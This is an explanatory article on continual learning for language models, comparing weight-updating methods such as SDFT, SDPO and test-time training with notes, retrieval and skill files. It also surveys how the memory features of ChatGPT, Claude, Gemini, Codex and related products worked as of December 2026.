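Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 are an example of context distillation, which trains a model to respond without some helpful text as it would have responded with it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a version called SDFT that uses the model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes its own response, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities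 towards the teacher's. In formal terms, it minimises

L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

where x is the question, c is the expert's answer, and D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In practice, the researchers found that measuring the distance in the opposite direction worked better.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy someone else's wording. SDFT instead corrects responses the model wrote itself, using a teacher whose writing is still close to the model's own, so the model has to change less. On one task, ordinary fine-tuning moved the model's probabilities almost twice as far from the original model's as the teacher's probabilities were.

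To test how well a model learns new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used articles about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after training on the articles' text. A model that always received the right article in its context scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%. In another test, a model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. SDFT largely preserved the earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning lost them.

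SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and took about four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in context. It did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with a 7-billion-weight model and seven points better with a 14-billion-weight model.

A related method, SDPO, replaces the expert's answer given to the teacher with feedback on the student's attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reported that, in training on one coding task, SDPO balanced learning against forgetting better than GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that gives every token in an answer the same credit.

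*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when training models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% in mathematics and GRPO 44.7%, compared with 32.7% before training. By the end, SDPO had fallen to 34.4% in mathematics. It scored 9.9% in tool use, where the untrained model had scored 48.9%. A version of SDPO with a quickly updated teacher collapsed to nearly zero. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

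Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the amount of detail in the training signal. SDPO makes every token a target, so it also reinforces odd formatting and mistaken reasoning. Because the teacher's weights follow the student's, these errors can feed back into later training. Updating the teacher only occasionally repaired much of the damage in single-task training.

They also found that performance fell most on tasks moderately similar to the training material. Training on any of the four subjects lowered SDPO's score on a test of graduate-level science, while very different abilities mostly stayed steady or improved. A model trained heavily on one firm's invoices might therefore get worse at payroll but still write good letters.

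These results show that self-distillation cannot be relied on to prevent forgetting, but they do not overturn those for SDFT, which uses expert answers and was tested on a shorter sequence of tasks. *iSDFT* (2026), which introduces a newer self-distillation method, cites Wang and colleagues' results as evidence that training a model on its own responses does not always preserve its earlier abilities.

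### Layers that learn during use

The methods so far need a separate training step. In test-time training, a model changes some of its weights as it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used this to replace much of the long context window. Their model reads about 1,000 tokens at a time, tries to predict each one, and then updates its weights:

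Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the prediction errors in block i)

The training signal comes from the text, so nobody has to label anything. Updates change only feed-forward modules in the last quarter of the model's layers. Each of these modules sits beside another that stays fixed during use, which protects knowledge from pretraining. During the original training, the developers optimise the starting weights for how well the model predicts after such updates.

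With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, the model used the extra text about as well as one that could look back at every token, and it ran 2.7 times faster. Its weights change as it reads, but each new text begins from the same starting weights, so what it learned is lost unless an operator saves the changed weights.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove the sharp division between fast and permanent learning. In a standard language model, the attention layers respond to every new token, but the feed-forward weights do not change during use. The paper's design, Hope, has blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while slow blocks change less often and retain what they learn longer.

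The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which a model learned two rare languages, first Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost the first language when it learned the second. With three speeds of memory, it did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone. The researchers built this version by modifying an 8-billion-weight model. The largest Hope model they trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights.

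### When a network stops being able to learn

A network that avoids forgetting can still fail at continual learning through loss of plasticity, in which earlier training leaves it less able to learn new things. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs max(0, w·x), where x is the input and w the unit's weights. If training changes w so that w·x is negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Its gradient is then also 0, so further training never changes it. As more units fail in this way, the network has fewer left to learn with.

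Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and others reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had trained networks on a long sequence of image-recognition tasks, each of which was to tell two new kinds of image apart. In one set of runs, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve.

One remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is. At each step it resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random starting weights. It sets their outgoing connections to zero so that the reset hardly disturbs what the network already does. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks throughout the experiments.

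Sutton now makes the broader claim that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with him and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab. The image experiments don't establish this, because they measured how well the network learned its newest task, and a network can learn the 2,000th task perfectly after forgetting the first 1,999. The method could plausibly reduce forgetting if its estimate of usefulness were also used to protect important units from change. Showing this would require testing old and new abilities together on a large language model.

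### Do scale and pretraining solve the problem?

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that the field overestimated how serious these failures are because it studied small networks. Developers already train large language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage destroyed the results of the one before.

Lampinen cites evidence that wider networks forget less, partly because their updates for different tasks interfere less. For a small step on new material, the error on an old task changes by approximately

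ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

If the gradients of the old and new tasks are at right angles, their dot product is 0 and the old task is unaffected. If they point in opposing directions, the error on the old task rises. In a wider network, the gradients of unrelated tasks can more easily be nearly at right angles.

Lampinen also cites findings that pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and that this advantage grows with model size. Common training techniques, such as normalising the signals between layers and gently shrinking the weights, reduce loss of plasticity. Some of the loss seen in experiments may also result from switching abruptly between tasks.

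Although some evidence favours larger models, Hou and colleagues describe a study of successive fine-tuning in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. In another study in their survey, training on a series of new tasks eroded models' safety behaviour as well as their general ability. Some apparent forgetting is recoverable. In one case, the model had kept its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to the old task, and freezing the lower layers largely prevented this loss.

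Lampinen says, fairly, that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced both failures without eliminating them. But developers' successful training stages consist of a few large updates, each carefully prepared and tested. An assistant that learned from one firm would receive many small updates on a narrow range of material. Lin and colleagues saw severe forgetting under that condition, although in a small model.

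### What stands in the way of a product

Even if a method never caused forgetting, someone would still have to decide what the model should learn. SDFT relies on expert answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversations to future work. A manager's message may be wrong or apply to only one invoice, and the manager can't correct trained weights directly the way they could correct a saved note.

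Developers also have to test each new version. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant handles 95% of test cases correctly and its developer wants to detect a fall of two points. By the rule of thumb for comparing success rates, this takes

16 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² = 1,900

cases. If 3,200 firms each had their own weights, one round of updates would require about 6 million test runs. Running the old and new versions on the same cases would reduce the number, but the tests would also have to cover related abilities, where Wang and colleagues found the most damage. Cursor avoids much of this cost by giving every customer the same updated model.

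Separate weights are also expensive to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 3,200 copies would need about 450 terabytes of storage. Computation costs more than storage. Providers keep prices down by processing many customers' requests together, which works because the requests all use the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that giving each user separate weights would prevent this. LoRA is cheaper because customers can share the main weights and differ only in the small additions, but it can't learn as much. The essay therefore expects early uses to involve updates shared by many users, or large firms that can justify paying for their own version.

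Sharing updates creates a privacy problem because language models can memorise their training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. If a provider trained a shared model on one firm's invoices, another customer might be able to extract a supplier's bank details. Goyal and colleagues note that replay adds to the risk, because the provider has to keep the sensitive material to rehearse it. Removing one customer's information from trained weights is also much harder than deleting a file.

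Bad updates are also hard to undo. After three updates, the weights are

θ₃ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃

Subtracting the update Δ₁ does not produce the model that would have existed without it, because the training software calculated the later updates Δ₂ and Δ₃ for a model that already included Δ₁. The safe course is to return to a saved version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and lose every later improvement. The developer could then repeat the good updates, but only if it had kept their training data, and a customer may have asked it to delete that data. If an assistant updated daily and an error was found only at a yearly audit, the developer might have to repeat hundreds of updates. If each customer has a separate LoRA addition, the provider can remove one customer's addition without affecting other customers, but that customer's assistant would lose everything it had learned about the customer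 through weight updates.

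## Are notes, retrieval and skill files enough, or must the weights change?

Changing a deployed model's weights is expensive and hard to undo, so avoiding it would be convenient. The dispute is whether changes to what *Continual Learning Exam* calls the saved state, along with developers' release of new models every few months, can do everything that learning on the job does for a person.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

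Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered Patel's June 2025 essay in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks expecting AI systems to learn as people do is a mistake, like trying to improve an airliner by making it more like a bird. Language models already pick up subtle context quickly, and Lambert expects larger models with more context to become indistinguishable from human learners without any new method. His evidence was mainly that ChatGPT's memory feature had become much better for him, so his claim is mostly a forecast.

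The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how this could work. When a model finishes a task, it writes short notes that stay in every later context, such as the language the company prefers. It also writes long documentation that it can open when needed. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and the model needs half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in

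500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

At 1,000 tokens of notes a day, a space of 500,000 tokens would last 500 days. By then the developer may have released a better model that can take over the notes, shorten them and continue. These figures are invented, but 1,000 tokens per task is generous if most notes only point to the documentation.

In this plan, notes hold what is specific to one firm, and each new model brings more general ability. Retraining also adds public information, after a delay. One commenter on the post expected Claude Opus 4.6 to know his writing only up to May 2025, the end of its training data. Retraining would not add a firm's private invoices unless the firm let the developer train on them.

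Notes also carry over to a new model. A firm that trained its own weights would have to repeat the training each time it switched to a better model. And a manager can read a note and correct it.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz responds to Patel's saxophone example. Unlike a music student, a model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, build its own tools, and start again from exactly the same state as often as the teacher likes. He is confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that plays the saxophone through a robot. To keep Claude Code from undoing an optimisation, he suggests giving the reason for it in a code comment, where the model will see it.

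Some experimental evidence supports this position. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent with frozen weights on a benchmark of banking requests. They report that verdicts on outcomes and later corrections were enough for the agent to learn, once the system turned each episode into rules it could retrieve.

The plan depends on models writing good notes, which is difficult because the model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches an untested way to train this skill. The model would write notes after each task, and its reward would be the scores of fresh copies using those notes on other tasks, minus a penalty for long notes. About 89% of these tasks would be similar to the original and 10% unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. The plan also has each new model compress the old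 notes. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, repeated rewriting of this kind removed the conditions under which lessons applied.

### The case for changing them

Keeping a year of experience in context would take a lot of memory. A clerk who reads and writes 40,000 tokens a day would go through 10 million in 250 working days. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, so a window of that size may not be far off. But at the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gave for Llama 3 70B, one assistant would need 3.2 terabytes of working memory to hold the year.

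The start-up Engram sells an alternative to notes, retrieval and skill files. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its founders want to put a team's knowledge into the weights, so that the model knows a company the way an employee of several years does.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares learning in context to choosing among hypotheses the model can already represent. If the true hypothesis lies far outside that range, more text won't help. He has in mind learning on the scale of human history, in which people invent new fields and then build further fields on them. A frozen model would have to hold centuries of interlocking ideas in its context, with nothing like them in its training data. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this at all, and thinks it would require at least changing the weights.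 His argument is therefore stronger for inventing a science than for learning how one firm handles its invoices.

Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of their interview, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a model learned before release is an approximation that needs continuous updating. This is a good reason to want continual learning, but it doesn't show that the updates must go into the weights, because a note about a new tax rate also updates the approximation. That conclusion needs a further premise about what notes cannot hold.

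Lampinen comes closer to supplying one in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. He believes language models are weakest at this cumulative learning. But he sees limits to both notes and training, since no context can hold every note and no developer can train a model on everything it has read.

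### Eight methods and four kinds of change

The most direct comparison so far is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley, the investment firm Capital Fund Management and elsewhere. They put Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, through sequences of learning stages and tested eight ways of updating it between stages:

- GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the version that scores best, while ACE edits a playbook.
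- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT adds a pull towards the answers the model would have given before the current stage.
- GRPO and SDPO use reinforcement learning. GRPO rewards correct answers, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones.
- Cartridges and In-place TTT compress context. Cartridges trains a block of stored context the size of 2,048 tokens for each stage and leaves the original weights fixed. In-place TTT adjusts some weights as it reads and resets them after each input.

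The researchers adapted SDFT and SDPO to fit this sequence, so the results don't directly test the versions by Shenfeld and others.

To measure learning across stages, they tested the model on every stage's questions after each stage. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on stage j after learning stage i, and there are K stages, then

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over stages 1 to K − 1

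forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over stages 2 to K

If an assistant scores 70% on invoices just after learning them and 55% after later learning payroll, its backward transfer is −15 points. Its forward transfer is positive if learning invoices raises its payroll score before any payroll training.

These are some of the results for each kind of change:

| What changed | Prompt-based methods | Methods that train the weights |
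|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance questions, then biology | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of the gain. ACE also improved and then declined. | SDFT finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects, the only method to do so. |
| Facts: monthly changes in Wikipedia | GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24, but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged ones. | GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts and kept the unchanged ones. SDFT fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. |
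| A weak trend: share prices after annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | Neither method predicted later years well. | SDFT reached about 0.62 on later years. GRPO got worse. |
| The agent's own earlier actions in a web app | ACE raised success on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%. | Fine-tuning raised success on three-step jobs from 0% to 40.0%. |

The researchers conclude that "continual learning is not a single capability" and that prompt-based methods alone are not enough for most kinds of change. But the quality of the evidence varies, and some of it favours workarounds more than the conclusion suggests.

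When the subjects changed, GEPA and ACE had to carry one prompt or playbook through all three stages. Each subject had its own answer format, and answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the forgetting may have been confusion about format. A harness that kept a separate skill file for each subject might have avoided much of the loss. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) similarly notes that agents in real use face a mixture of tasks with one shared harness, so an update for one task affects all the later ones. It adds that most earlier tests covered a single subject.

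The results for changing facts are the least reliable because the questions came from every kind of edit to Wikipedia, including reformatting. For example, the only accepted answer for São Paulo's "twinned administrative body" was Buenos Aires, though a city can have many twins. A repeat of the test used clearer kinds of fact, a language model to filter out cosmetic edits, and partial credit for nearly correct answers. In the repeat, the loss of unchanged facts disappeared. The model didn't learn the changes with SFT or SDFT, but with GRPO and SDPO it scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 before training.

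None of the eight methods learned most of the changed facts, but they did not include the obvious workaround, a plain memory store that looks up the current value. A store like that worked well in the test by Zhou and colleagues, though on a short list of much simpler changes.

Learning from share prices is in principle the strongest case for changing the weights, because no single report contains a lesson a model could write down. GEPA added generic advice about financial analysis to its prompt. SDFT did better on later years, but training ended in 2020 and each year had only 50 test reports. The last score for a future year can therefore cover only 50 reports, and chance alone commonly moves such a score by about 7 points. GRPO's failure also shows that training the weights does not help when the reward is mostly noise.

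The web-app jobs were chains in which each step depended on the previous one, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook and weight training both helped, but the comparison is not fair. ACE ran on a model with 32 billion weights and learned from about 25 to 30 chains, with no separate test set. Fine-tuning ran on the smaller model, which learned from 1,360 successful three-step runs by a stronger model. Success fell as the chains grew longer, and the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step jobs.

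These results all come from small models, mostly one with 8 billion weights and its reasoning mode switched off. Stronger models tend to make better use of notes, as the tests of KEEL suggested. *ContinualSkillBench*, which tests agents on sequences of 100 related subtasks, also finds that gains from earlier tasks vary greatly between models and subjects. The Berkeley results are therefore good evidence that different changes need different kinds of update, but they don't show much about what a frontier model with a good harness still can't learn.

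### Reading a fact and training on it

A model can draw different conclusions from the same text depending on whether it reads the text or trains on it. A model trained on "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", a failure called the reversal curse. A bookkeeping model trained on "Marlow Packaging's account number ends in 4417" might not be able to say whose account ends in 4417, which a bookkeeper needs to know when an unexplained payment appears.

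Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its context or through fine-tuning. They invented the material so that the model could not already know it. In one test, the model learned descriptions of fictional celebrities with the name always first, then had to pick the name that matched a description. It scored near the maximum with the whole dataset in context and near zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model chose names it had seen as answers in training, whatever the question.

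The difference was smaller in other tests. One used an invented hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for every name and property. In that test, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Reading still did better overall, but neither approach worked well for categories with only one fact in the material.

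Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the material and write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, before training on these and the original text. This closed most of the gap, and the trained model often did better than one that had the material in context. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3 models that learned invented facts one after another. Varied restatements of each fact narrowed the gap between reciting it and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4.

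These results favour putting material in the context when it fits. With the largest datasets, however, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of the documents, because the documents interfered with one another as the context grew. Training the material into the weights may therefore work better for large collections, if someone prepares the training data well.

### One frozen model, two harnesses

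ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model did with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

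| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the cause in July, based on tests of the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself.

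The two scores come from the same model. At maximum effort, the harness alone accounts for 36 points, so a low score on a test of learning can't by itself show that the weights need to change. Astra also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96.0% of levels with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort.

The gap doesn't measure lasting learning, because both harnesses carry information only within a single game. A test of that would have to check whether playing 99 games makes a model better at the hundredth. The games also have fixed rules and closed goals, as ARC Prize points out, and are tiny compared with the new fields Byrnes has in mind.

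The result also weakens the case that readable notes are enough. Astra wrote dense notes in its own shorthand, and it did much worse with only these notes than with its hidden reasoning intact. Users can't read or correct that reasoning, so a firm that relied on it would lose one of the main advantages of notes. The gap might narrow if developers trained models to write better notes.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Press reports often compared Sol's 7.8% with a 99.9% score for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that those two scores came from different harnesses, correcting the outlet's own coverage.

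### Notes first, weights later

The two positions come closer together if a system saves notes immediately and trains on some of them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes in a footnote that its plan turns into weight-level learning as the time between model releases shrinks from 50 days to a day or an hour. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects this to happen gradually, with developers adding a fine-tuning run every week and eventually every day, and a growing share of the data coming from real work. Cursor already does something like this for one shared model, on a five-hour cycle.

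Lampinen sees two plausible routes to continual learning. In the first, a system would write notes and inferences, retrieve them when needed, and later train on them. He thinks cost and technical difficulty may be the only obstacles. The second would remove the boundary between context and weights, because the brain has no such sharp division. Connections between neurons change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime. Designs such as Hope are early attempts at the second route.

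For the bookkeeping assistant, the first route would leave the tax rate in a dated note, where the manager can correct it. The closing procedure could go into the weights after an audit had confirmed a year of closings, and the notes would remain as the record. If the training went wrong, or a better model came out, the developer could return to the released weights and train again from corrected notes. This would make a bad update easier to repair, but the firm would still have to pay for its own weights.

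Researchers could test the two positions by giving versions of one strong model a year of a firm's work. Two versions would use the same good harness, but one would also train on its notes at intervals. A third, with its notes wiped before each task, would show how much the other two had learned. If notes, retrieval and skill files are enough, the first two should do equally well on new tasks even after the notes far outgrow the context window. If the weights must change, the trained version should pull ahead as the material grows, especially on tasks that need many connected lessons at once. Its lead would have to be large enough to justify the cost of training, and it would have to keep its other abilities.

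Such a test would not settle Byrnes's claim about inventing new fields. A more relevant test would expand Lampinen and colleagues' nonsense hierarchy from 110 categories to the size of a university subject and ask questions that depend on many parts of it. If a frozen model with notes and retrieval answered these as well as a model trained on the same material, his argument would be much weaker for ordinary jobs.

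## Which of the five abilities do today's products have?

As of December 2026, the leading AI assistants can store facts and stated preferences, and coding agents can also save procedures. They are unreliable at turning experience into general lessons, and none is known to learn from results that arrive months later. Almost all of this learning happens outside the model's weights, in text that the harness copies into the context.

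### ChatGPT

OpenAI's first memory feature, released in April 2024, was a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. The entries tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats without a request, and in June 2026 it released a more capable version. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, named after this process, gives the example of a note that a user is going to Singapore in July. After the trip, the process changes the note to say that the user went there in July 2026.

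According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can also draw on custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary leaves some things out, and the list of sources that may appear under an answer can also be incomplete. A manager can therefore correct an old tax rate in the summary without knowing whether another copy remains. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete it. To remove it completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat, and any copy in a file or connected app.

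Each ChatGPT account has its own memory, and updating it does not change the model's weights. OpenAI may still train later models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. By default, it does not train on content from business accounts. This kind of training produces a new model for all users, so it is a poor way to teach one firm's assistant about that firm.

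### Claude

In August 2026 Anthropic merged the memory of its chat assistant with that of Claude Cowork, an agent that does office tasks such as drafting updates and building budgets. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the merged memory as a list of short files on separate topics, which Claude adds to during a chat. If a user mentions in a chat that memos should be shorter, Cowork can make its next memo shorter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, the merger doesn't cover Claude Code or Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer.

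Users can read, edit and delete each memory file. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that a company's account owners can switch memory on or off but can't view or edit an employee's memories, although administrators can export them. The system doesn't log individual edits, so an auditor couldn't use the log to find out when an employee changed a note. Under the previous system, deleting a conversation also removed it from memory. Now the notes remain, so a user can have a note with no record of where it came from.

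OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's list of separate memories with a summary that ChatGPT continually rewrites, while Anthropic replaced Claude's summary, which was rewritten every 24 hours, with separate files. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, repeated rewriting removed the conditions under which lessons applied. Claude's design might therefore be better at preserving an exception such as "except for the auditors", and ChatGPT's might be better at removing notes that are no longer true. Nobody appears to have compared the two products on this.

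### Gemini

Users can type what they want Gemini to remember into a settings page or ask it to remember something during a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A feature called Personal Intelligence also draws on past chats and connected Google services, including Gmail, Calendar, Photos and YouTube. Google says Gemini will try to refer to the information it used from these services so that users can check it.

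According to Google's description in March 2026, users chose which services to connect to the feature. To make Gemini forget something, they had to delete every chat that mentioned it and disconnect any service that contained it. Gemini might take days to reflect a changed or deleted email. The feature was available only to paying adults in the US, and not on work or school accounts.

Google has since extended memory to Gemini Live, the version for spoken conversation. 9to5Google (2026) tested it in June and found that it could refer to earlier chats, although an Android settings page still listed the feature as "coming soon".

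### Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents keep much of what they learn in ordinary files. Claude Code reads standing instructions from CLAUDE.md in the project's folder, and Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. Both can also use skill files. Anyone with access can read and edit these files, and the agent can change them as it works. If a team keeps them in the project's shared code repository, one person's correction can reach every colleague's agent. Few other consumer products share lessons between users so easily.

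Codex now also runs in the cloud. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that each task gets an isolated environment containing the project's repositories, tools and dependencies. A lesson saved in the repository would therefore be available to the next task.

*Continual Learning Exam* places Claude Cowork and Codex at the first tier of its five-tier scale of learning ability, with signs of the second because they can choose what to keep and reuse. At the first tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from, when it updates and how it stores the result. At the second, the agent makes these decisions itself and revises what it has learned. An agent at the third tier could adapt its way of learning to an unfamiliar field without people designing a new procedure.

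### Dots

OpenAI announced Dots, a line of always-on agents, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. Each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can keep working after a conversation ends. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* lists invoicing among the intended uses, so a Dot comes close to the imaginary bookkeeping assistant. Dots were first available on some of the more expensive plans, and OpenAI has since extended them to its $20-a-month Plus plan (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2 December 2026).

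A Dot can carry context from one channel to another, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. Users can set rules for it, such as requiring it to ask before taking certain actions. OpenAI also says Dots learn from user feedback. That could mean anything from saving a note to changing the weights, but a note is more likely, given how ChatGPT's memory works.

### Products that change the weights

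Cursor is the clearest example of a product whose model weights change because people use it. It updates one coding model for all users based on their responses, and users can't inspect or edit the changes.

Transformer reports that Google's Vertex AI, a platform for building commercial AI applications, lets customers adapt Gemini models using LoRA. The customer supplies the training examples and decides when to run the training. A firm could train a model on last year's corrected invoices, but the model would not learn from this year's unless someone prepared them and trained it again.

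As of early December 2026, no large laboratory is known to have announced a general assistant whose weights keep updating from each customer's use after release. Transformer quotes a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nothing released so far clearly meets that description.

### What works and what is missing

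OpenAI has published more about its memory tests than the other makers described here. The tests, which OpenAI designed and ran itself, check whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows preferences and takes account of the passage of time. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the score for factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and the score for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. None of the three criteria explicitly covers leaving a preference out where it doesn't belong, which models did badly at in the tests by Lu, Wu and Zhang.

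In the table, M marks a maker's claim about its own product, and I marks a finding by independent researchers. Most of the independent experiments tested a model or a research prototype rather than the memory features that customers use. They show which tasks are difficult but don't give a failure rate for any product.

| Ability | What products do | By what means | How well tested | What is missing |
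|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry facts from one chat to another (M). | Saved notes, summaries and searches of past chats (M) | ChatGPT scored 82.8% on OpenAI's recall test (M). | Drawing conclusions from stored facts. Research systems scored at most 8% on questions that combined several facts (I). |
| Skill acquisition | Coding agents save procedures and reuse them (M). | Skill files, scripts and project instructions (M) | Codex and Gemini CLI succeeded on 61.9% of tasks with skill files and 59.1% with no prior experience (I). | Fluency that grows with repetition. Agents have to reread their instructions each time (I). |
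| Consolidation | ChatGPT combines many chats into one picture of the user (M). | Background rewriting of text (M) | In a puzzle experiment, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 38.5% after ten rounds of updating its lessons (I). | A dependable way to keep a lesson's conditions when rewriting it (I) |
| Learning from sparse or delayed feedback | Dots learn from user feedback, and Cursor's models learn from users' responses (M). | Shared weight updates at Cursor (M). The method for Dots is unclear. | Cursor's training made users keep the agent's edits 2.28% more often (M). | Learning from results that arrive months later. Cursor is still adapting its training to waits of hours (M). |
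| Preference updating | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save stated preferences and pick up others from chats (M). | Saved notes, summaries and connected apps (M) | ChatGPT scored 71.3% on OpenAI's preference test (M). | Noticing unannounced changes. The best of 25 models scored 52.8% on a test that included them (I). |

### Missing or withheld?

AI companies could provide some of the missing learning today if they accepted the cost or the risk. For example, OpenAI offered the new version of ChatGPT's memory to paying users first. It says it began extending the feature to free users only after cutting the computation needed to serve them to about a fifth of the earlier amount.

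Other gaps exist to protect privacy. By default, Claude doesn't save information about subjects such as health, religion or politics, though users can change this. According to Anthropic, it never saves certain other information, such as financial account numbers, even on request. A bookkeeping assistant built on Claude's memory would therefore have to look up a supplier's account number in the firm's records each time, which is probably safer.

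Memory is often most restricted in workplace products. Claude's memory is off by default on Team and Enterprise plans, and it isn't available to organisations with certain agreements on health data, public-sector work or data retention. OpenAI turns off its improved memory by default in healthcare and other regulated workspaces. A firm that tries an assistant with its default settings may therefore conclude that the technology can't learn, when an administrator just hasn't switched memory on.

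Safety also limits what Dots can do with what they learn. When a Dot has no assigned task, it researches on its own using the user's connected apps. In this mode it can read but can't send messages or change anything, according to The Indian Express.

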